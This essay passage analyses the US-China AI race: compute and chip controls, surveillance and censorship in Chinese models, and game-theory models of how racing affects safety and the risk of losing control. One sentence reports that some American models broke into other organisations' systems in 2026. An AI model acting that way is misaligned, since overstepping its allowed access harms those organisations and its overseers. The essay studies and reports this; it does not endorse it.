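Parrack's ratio of nine to one is at the high end of the estimates. Epoch AI's data on chip imports, which Bogaart and colleagues summarise, show that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The US share of new compute has been rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

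Epoch's researchers worked from customs records, which is possible because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Smuggling complicates this method. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is almost nine times the power of the computing equipment at one of China's largest AI data centres, which Epoch AI profiles in *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

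Chinese companies can also rent American chips through the cloud without importing them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the rules set no limit on such customers and that cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to them. Smuggling and renting both give China more compute than official trade suggests.

Other errors overstate China's computing power. Analysts usually convert every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its top speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a method that ChinaTalk explains in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* This overstates what Chinese chips can do in practice, because the software that runs on them is unstable and poorly documented. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

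American compute is also divided among several rival companies, so the national total doesn't show how much any one of them has. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese government pooled the country's chips for a single project, it would narrow or close that gap.

China is unlikely to catch up soon by making its own chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Nvidia can therefore produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei can with Chinese-made memory. Epoch expects these ratios to be 11 and nine by 2028, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times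 as much. Huawei can produce more by using stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, but even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

Even so, the Chinese government intends to invest $532 billion over five years, according to Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. If officials are counting calculations at 16-bit precision, their 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops equals the computing power of about ten million H100s, or some 120 data centres the size of Horinger today.

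### Robots, electricity and everyday use

No single statistic compares how widely the two countries use AI. China's internet authority counted 515 million users of generative AI in mid-2025, about 37% of the population. In a survey earlier that year, the Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. These figures are old and measure different things, but they don't suggest a large gap in either direction. Private investment in AI reached $286 billion in the United States in 2025, far more than in any other country, though investment is a poor guide to how widely people use AI.

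China is ahead in factory automation. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI, but with them China has the factories, suppliers and technicians to put AI into machines if the models become good enough. That may take a while, since robots have a success rate of only 12% on real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index.

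China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity faster. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) therefore treats power as a separate part of the contest. At present China lacks the chips to take full advantage of its electricity, while American companies have chips but often wait years for a grid connection. If Chinese chips improve, plentiful power will matter more, because an inefficient chip can still be useful where electricity is cheap.

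The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy, chiefly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, puts their prices as low as one-seventeenth those of comparable American models. CAISI found a smaller cost advantage when it compared the full cost of finishing the same tasks. DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than an American model of similar ability.

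These companies' models are popular but have not yet made them rich. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Revenue understates China's reach, because an open-weight model can spread widely without earning its developer anything. But China has less control over the users of its models than download counts might suggest, since an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers can keep using it whatever the Chinese government decides.

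### "AI Plus"

China's main AI policy document focuses on getting AI widely used. The "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025 by the State Council, the national cabinet, covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, though it is unclear how officials will measure this. By 2035 it expects China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". The plan also calls for better models and chips, but sets no target date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

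The Communist Party kept this emphasis in its October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. The Party wants China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. At a global AI conference in Shanghai in 2026, China again stressed putting AI to work in every industry and helping poorer countries use it.

Some Chinese companies talk much more like their American rivals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese business publication in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point and the goal was superintelligence.

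On one reading, China has a different goal from the United States. Its leaders want AI to raise productivity in an economy with a shrinking workforce, and they see models as a means to that end. Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests this is a good way to become powerful. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman also start from the view that the two countries have taken different approaches.

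The other reading is that China is a fast follower that would race for AGI if it could. A government without enough chips to compete at the frontier has good reason to emphasize applications. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Chinese technology leaders played down hopes of overtaking the United States. Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would pass the top American ones within three to five years.

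Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist, and Chinese officials have openly discouraged some purchases. A government that expected AGI within two or three years and wanted to get there first would buy every good chip it could. This suggests that the leadership values self-reliance over speed, though the smuggling suggests that many companies would choose differently.

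The first reading fits the state better, and the second fits the laboratories. American accelerationists are wrong if they think the Chinese government is already racing to build superintelligence, but its priorities could change quickly. If an American company showed that AI could automate AI development, Chinese leaders might well decide that frontier AI mattered, and they could start by building on the work of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

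### Selling chips or withholding them

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence for chips above certain performance limits and for much of the equipment used to make them. Nvidia designed slower chips to stay under the limits, and officials then changed the limits. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked one of these slower chips, allowed it again a few months later, and in December agreed to sales of the much faster H200.

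Accelerationists disagree about whether this was a mistake. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI in 2025, wanted to keep the world building on American technology. Programmers who learn Nvidia's software write more programs for it, which makes its chips more useful and harder to replace. A ban pushes Chinese customers towards Huawei and gives it the money and experience to improve. The newsletter Geopolitechs describes a possible outcome in which Chinese developers are so tied to domestic chips and software that Nvidia would be shut out of the market even if Washington later lifted its controls.

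Aschenbrenner and others who want to move fast because of China draw the opposite conclusion, because a rival can use the chips it buys to train its own models. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would match around 37 data centres the size of Horinger. Chinese companies could also use the chips to build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

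Both sides of the debate over selling chips to China say they want the United States to win, but they define winning differently. One side means having the most customers, so it argues that American companies should not abandon the Chinese market. The other means having the best models and the most compute, so it sees China as the last country that should get the chips. Supporters of pacing usually side with those who would withhold chips, because a larger lead in compute would give American developers more room to slow down.

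Huawei's output is currently limited by a shortage of memory rather than of customers, so the extra orders it gets from American bans cannot produce many more chips before about 2028. Selling chips to China also seems unlikely to keep it dependent on Nvidia while Beijing is steering buyers away. Both points support withholding chips for the next few years. The case for selling is stronger over ten years, since a Huawei protected from competition may eventually solve its problems and export to the rest of the world.

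Controls work only if the government enforces them. Washington tightened the rules again just before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the strains on US-China relations. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including a bill that would let officials control remote access to chips, such as renting them through the cloud. Huang, who lost and then regained his post at Nvidia, has had to face Congress, where many members are alarmed about smuggling.

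In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes two options, bargaining with China over controls or enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle course more likely. Its analysts put recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, at the centre of the debate. If that happens soon, compute will matter most in the next two or three years, when Huawei is weakest and each chip sold helps China most. If AI instead spreads slowly, as electricity did, a few years of scarce chips will hurt China less, and the lost customers may matter more to the United States.

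## Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

People who want to race and people who want to slow down often agree on premise 5, that an authoritarian lead would be worse for the world than an American one. Dario Amodei, who now supports pacing, writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He expects projects tied to the Communist Party to run alignment risks that American companies try to prevent. If those projects escaped the risks, he thinks they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei mostly asserts this rather than demonstrating it.

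The premise combines three claims. There is good evidence that AI helps the Chinese government repress its own people, mixed evidence that China spreads this use of AI abroad, and thin evidence that a dominant China would impose its values on everyone else.

### Facial recognition and protest

Analysts cited by Lawfare estimate that China has over half of the world's surveillance cameras, many with facial recognition. It is hard to establish whether the technology prevents protest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison of areas with more and less of it could therefore make it look useless even if it worked.

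In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI. When a prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, had about 18 more incidents in a quarter (one standard deviation), its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations), on top of an average of 1.7. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people a year later and put a larger share of the recruits in desk jobs.

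To find out whether the purchases worked, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether a protest goes ahead but is outside officials' control. The same weather led to fewer incidents in places where police had more AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and more AI combined with more cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks.

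AI purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so prefectures with more AI may also have tightened control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked whether past unrest, police hiring or officials' career incentives explained the result, and none did. In two of the four versions of their main test, however, the effect is significant only at the 10% level. The study is good evidence that facial recognition helps to suppress protest, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

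The suppliers benefited too. Within two years of a first security contract signed after high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the company was three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts can give developers access to government data, such as street video, that they can reuse in other products. These gains count against the hope of e/acc's founders that a tightly controlled society will fall behind on its own. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or its AI industry mainly on repression.

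Chinese police did all of this with technology they already have, and an American lead in frontier models would not undo it. Better models could make repression worse, for instance by reading private messages that no police force has the staff to read. But even if the United States led, China would get those models some months later. The first claim is therefore a strong reason to fear what the Chinese government does with AI, but a much weaker reason to care which country gets each model first.

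### Selling surveillance abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers collected data on 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215, but their customers differed. Among the hundred largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. The average mature democracy made 1.6 deals with Chinese companies and 2.4 with American ones.

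Rich countries buy more advanced technology in general, so the researchers used trade in other advanced products, such as robots, as a baseline. Against this baseline, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was close to zero. Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. This pattern did not appear among mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

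The effect of the purchases is less clear. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. With so few countries, chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. Elections also became less free and fair in countries that bought from China during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the purchases and the decline. Countries that bought from American companies during unrest had a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain.

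These sales suggest that China willingly supplies governments that already want to control their people. That does harm if it makes repression cheaper, but such governments can get the technology in other ways. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, police in Moscow have used the metro's facial-recognition payment system, which Russian partnerships developed, to identify people who had joined earlier protests.

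### Censorship in Chinese models

Language models could extend China's political controls much further than cameras can, because people abroad use the models to learn about the world. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the American models refused less than 3% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering.

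Pan and Xu did not prove that regulation causes the censorship, but Chinese companies have an obvious reason to censor. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and developers must pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that developers submit 2,000 questions for this assessment, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, by refusing or by staying within official limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

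CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, also asked four Chinese models about 37 countries and territories in April 2026. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but went on to praise the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, such material replaced much or all of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. The experiment has weaknesses, since CEIAS asked each question only once, used an AI model to score the answers, and sent its requests through an intermediary that may add its own instructions.

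Tests that count only refusals would miss answers like the one about Australia. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models while the answers moved closer to the official line. He used a few dozen prompts and a single AI judge, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Not every Chinese model follows that line, though. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, and it answered yes and listed who had documented the violations.

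American models also show Beijing's influence. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, reports that commercial models are more positive about China's leaders and institutions when people ask in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among these models. Models learn from internet text, and much of the Chinese text comes from state media. An American lead would not change that. Still, an American company is allowed to release a model that criticises its own government, while a Chinese company needs official approval before releasing a model.

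### Whether censorship survives adaptation

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the censorship filters that a company such as DeepSeek applies in its own app. The rest of the censorship is in the model's parameters, which the new owner can change. This matters because developers had built more than 100,000 models on Qwen by 2025, according to *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025).

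Testers for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese government's slant. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a Ugandan chatbot, built on Qwen, that repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and softens criticism of Uganda's government.

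Other developers report success in reducing censorship. The company Interpretic AI found that Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to 98 of 113 sensitive questions, and that a version with edited parameters censored only four. These figures come from the Taiwanese digest *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), which found no independent replication and notes that the company was testing its own product. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that another company, CTGT, trained a new model on DeepSeek's answers. CTGT had expected the new model to inherit some of the censorship, but the findings suggested otherwise.

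The two sets of results are compatible if refusals are easier to remove than bias. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that models hobbyists had edited to stop refusing still gave biased answers about Taiwan, and that the answers varied with the Chinese script used in the question. A skilled developer who looks for censorship can probably remove most of it, but a school that uses a cheap downloaded model unchanged will keep all of it.

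So far, users abroad don't seem to mind the censorship much. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers compete well on the world market despite it. Low prices and open weights attract many of these users, so an American company that wants to limit the influence of Chinese models would probably achieve more by releasing a good, inexpensive open-weight model than by extending its lead at the frontier.

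### What Beijing says it wants

The third claim is a forecast about a situation that has never existed, and China's stated aims only partly indicate what would happen. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, China released an action plan for the global governance of AI. The Chinese plan gives the United Nations a central role, promises to share AI with poorer countries, calls for common safety standards and lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

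Xi Jinping repeated the offer of openness and sharing in July 2026. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi called in the same speech for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two. Its approval system already lets officials hold back a model. The published test mostly concerns a model's answers to users, but officials could also hold back a model because it has dangerous abilities.

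Respect for sovereignty would let each government use AI as it likes. This would be bad for dissidents in autocracies, but it is close to the opposite of imposing one country's values on the world, and it matches the export record. However, stated principles are weak evidence of what a government will do. China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for 50 years from 1997, but in 2020 it imposed a national security law that ended most organised opposition there. A dominant China would be most likely to use force against Taiwan. In the CEIAS test, the official position replaced 81% of answers about Taiwan, including some about food. China's neighbours have good reason to worry, though none of this shows that China would try to govern Brazil or France.

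Chinese commentators reply that talk of a race serves American dominance. Chen (2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Xin says that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fear-mongering after he argued that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead allows. The complaint is self-interested, since China would gain if the United States gave up its lead. It is also partly accurate, because the White House openly seeks dominance in AI. But neither Xin nor the ministry addresses how Chinese police use AI.

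### Power in American hands

An American lead could also concentrate power. A few companies would hold it first, and their unelected executives could soon command more automated workers than any government has staff. Anthropic already decides which organisations may use its best model to defend their software.

Governments could abuse such power too. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. The Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition got by with fewer recruits. A president or prime minister who could automate much of the state would also need fewer people's consent. Elections, courts, a free press and competing companies make abuse less likely in the United States than in China, where one party controls or can overrule all of them.

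That comparison describes today's governments, but whoever holds power when very capable AI arrives will control the lead, and so will their successors. Americans who want their country to win should ask whether they would still want it to win with the politicians they trust least in office. An accelerationist can answer that this is a reason to limit what presidents and companies may do with AI, not to let China go first. That answer is fair if Congress and the courts set the limits before they are needed. For now, the objection weakens the case for preferring an American lead but doesn't defeat it.

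### How much added risk an American lead is worth

A developer's values matter only if people can control the AI it builds. If the AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, it makes little difference whether the developer was American or Chinese. Bauschard accuses Amodei of forgetting this and treating AI as an obedient tool whenever he discusses China. The charge is too strong, because Amodei names alignment failure as the first danger of a Chinese lead. But advocates of racing still need to say how much extra risk of losing control they would accept to keep China from leading.

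Suppose that a future with an American lead is worth 1, that loss of control is a catastrophe worth 0, and that a Chinese lead is worth *v*. If *r* is the chance of losing control, and *c* the chance that China leads when people do keep control, the expected value is

(1 − r) × [1 − c(1 − v)].

Suppose someone strongly prefers an American lead and thinks a Chinese one would destroy 90% of the future's value, so that *v* is 0.1. Suppose also that pacing carries a 5% chance of losing control and a 30% chance of a Chinese lead, and that racing would cut the chance of a Chinese lead to 10%. Pacing is then worth 0.95 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 0.69. Racing is worth more until its chance of losing control reaches about 24%, so this person should stop supporting it if it adds more than about 19 percentage points of risk.

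These probabilities are illustrative. The table gives the break-even point, in added percentage points of risk, for other assumptions, keeping the chance of losing control with pacing at 5%.

| Value of a Chinese lead (American lead = 1) | Racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead from 15% to 10% | From 30% to 10% | From 50% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |
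| 0.1 | 4.7 | 19 | 38 |

As a rule of thumb, the most risk worth adding is the reduction in the chance of a Chinese lead multiplied by the share of value that such a lead would destroy. Even a strong preference for America can't justify much risk if racing hardly changes who leads. But someone who thinks permanent life under such a regime would be worse than extinction could accept more risk. If *v* is −1, the limits in the first two columns rise to about 12 and 48 points.

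Doubts about American power change the result only slightly. If there is an even chance that an American lead would turn out as badly as a Chinese one, the 19 points fall to 17. The drop is small because a worse future under American leadership would also be less of a loss if people lost control of AI.

Amodei's point about careless Chinese developers also has only a modest effect on the limit. If a Chinese lead doubled the chance of losing control from 5% to 10%, the table's 3.9-point limit would rise to about 4.7. It isn't obvious that Chinese developers would be that much more careless, since the models known to have broken into other organisations' systems in 2026 were American.

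A much larger correction comes from recognizing that China might lead for years without dominating the world. Suppose that one Chinese lead in five would turn into the dominance that destroys 90% of the future's value, and that the other four would make no difference. A Chinese lead is then worth 0.82 on average. Someone who fears Chinese dominance as much as before should now refuse to race if racing adds more than 3.5 points of risk, or more than 0.9 points if racing only cuts the chance of a Chinese lead from 15% to 10%.

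## What racing does to safety

Part of the extra risk from racing comes from the rival, but the break-even figures are calculated as if the United States could choose the whole amount. A developer that expects its competitor to skip tests has a reason to skip some too, and the competitor can reason the same way. Since 2013, game theorists have studied how far this goes and what could stop it.

### Two teams and one prize

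*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and several later papers start from this model. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

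Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures how strongly someone believes premise 5. A person who thinks a Chinese lead would destroy 90% of the future's value has an enmity of 0.9.

Suppose two teams each have a capability somewhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by the same amount. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, because it replaces a rival's success with the team's own. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds danger. The team stops cutting when *s* × *e* = ½. At full enmity (*e* =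 1), both teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and half of all such races end in disaster.

If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the result depends on the capability gap, Δ. To overtake the leader, whose safety level is *s*, the weaker team must set its own safety below *s* − Δ. This is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, the weaker team's payoff from losing, where *e* is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* before its rival has a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. With the same gap and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6.

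The table gives the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, that follows from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

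The danger usually rises with the number of teams and falls when there is less enmity between them. The last row is safer than the first because teams differ more in capability, so a team gains less by cutting corners. Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every row, because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and teams that know they are close have the most to gain from a small cut in safety.

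Nobody can measure *c* or *s* for a real company, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that precautions always slow development. If Rao is right that careless developers lose more time to accidents than careful ones lose to testing, some precautions don't slow development overall, and the race is less dangerous than it appears in the table.

### When a lead makes the leader careful

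In that model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one state's score is higher by *k*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *k*)),

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 2, a state with an advantage of 0.1 wins 55% of the time, and when *m* is 20 it wins 88% of the time. Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, since a small cut in safety then buys a large gain in the chance of winning. A government that exaggerates how much a few months' lead will settle is therefore giving itself, and any rival that believes it, a reason to take more risk.

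Luck also affects whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners to win. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6, the value at which an advantage of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. When *m* is higher and luck matters less, secrecy is safer.

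The best formal support for racing to get ahead comes from cases where one side has a large lead and both sides know it. In the most decisive races, the leader's safety level is again Δ/*e*. At an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 22%, a lead of 0.6 allows 67%, and a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety. Aschenbrenner follows the same logic when he calls for a comfortable lead that would let the United States slow down at a dangerous moment.

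But the leader in this model is safe because it gives up most of its advantage to take precautions. A country that builds a lead and keeps racing gets no safety from it. The model also takes capabilities as given, so it can't show that racing is a good way to build the lead. If American companies get further ahead by testing less, they take the risk now in the hope of being careful later. Export controls on chips could widen the gap without that risk.

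A lead also helps less when the country behind is desperate. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits to catch up before using a risky technology. A capable laggard that strongly fears defeat may deploy it at once, in which case the shared danger falls if it catches up.

A simple calculation shows why both hostility and capability matter. Suppose a laggard that expects to lose can gamble on an unsafe system, which wins the race with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. The gamble is worth taking if

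*e* > *d*/(*w* + *d*).

If *d* is 10% and *w*, the laggard's chance of winning, is 30%, the laggard gambles when its enmity is above 0.25. If *w* is only 2%, it gambles only when its enmity is above 0.83. A huge lead therefore discourages gambling, but a moderate lead over a frightened rival may provoke it. China is several months behind America on models and has perhaps a ninth of its compute, and nobody knows which of these situations that gap resembles.

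A lead also doesn't stop the country behind from causing a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's precautions affect the outcome. In these races, both states take less care because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version fits AI well, since a Chinese company that trains a dangerous system six months after an American company does can still lose control of it.

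### Rivals who can watch each other

In these races each side chooses its precautions once, whereas real developers can watch one another for years and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady pace. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle.

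When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses at some point to let safety research or its rival catch up. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Both firms earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if the yearly risk of disaster is above

(1 − *g*) × *a*,

where *a* is how fast profits grow when both race, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed. If *a* is 10% a year and *g* is one half, the threshold is 5% a year. Firms that race at a constant risk just below it have a chance of nearly 40% of causing a disaster within ten years. The threshold is so high because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, not anyone else's losses.

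Self-interest can therefore restrain a race without a government, but only when the danger is already large and the companies believe it is. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Knowing more about a rival often increased the danger in the one-shot races, but when companies can respond to each other, they need that knowledge to see that a rival has slowed down.

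Rival AI firms need to trust each other to stop racing. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models firms that each suspect their rival may never stop. In the model, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while at moderate trust the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster comes. Two sensible firms almost always stop if trust is high. Better monitoring doesn't always help at moderate trust, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

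The two papers describe companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### The security dilemma

States, unlike companies, also face the risk that a rival may attack. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The other country arms in response, and both end up in more danger, even if neither wanted a conflict.

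AI makes the balance of power harder to judge because nobody can count it the way spies count missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that two governments could judge that balance so differently that both expect to win a war. They also fear that a race would push armed forces to automate decisions, including nuclear ones, and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

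The best-known argument of this kind, made by Katzke and Futerman (2024) in *The Manhattan Trap*, uses the assumptions behind racing to argue against it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, and if an American project could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would have good reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

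Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but one that large uses too much electricity and too many people to hide. Or China might expect to win, but that means a race so close that the leader has no time for safety. Spying changes the problem without solving it, because China keeps up if its agents can steal the results and has more reason to attack if they can't.

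The same assumptions imply a greater risk of losing control. An AI that could defeat any army would be the worst system to lose control of. As Alexander also argued, progress fast enough to make a lead decisive leaves little time for safety work. Katzke and Futerman add that a system strong enough to dominate other countries would also give the few Americans who ran it power over everyone else in the United States.

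They conclude that both countries should prefer joint restraint. Their example gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* should hold back if 10*p* is more than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above one in nine. Game theorists call this kind of game a trust dilemma.

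That result depends heavily on the 2 points for winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the country would race whatever its rival did, as in the classic prisoner's dilemma. The choice therefore depends on whether the United States would be better off as the sole possessor of superintelligence than in a world where nobody has it. Katzke and Futerman argue that war, loss of control and tyranny at home make sole possession much worse. Someone who expects American developers to keep control and American institutions to survive will give winning alone a higher score.

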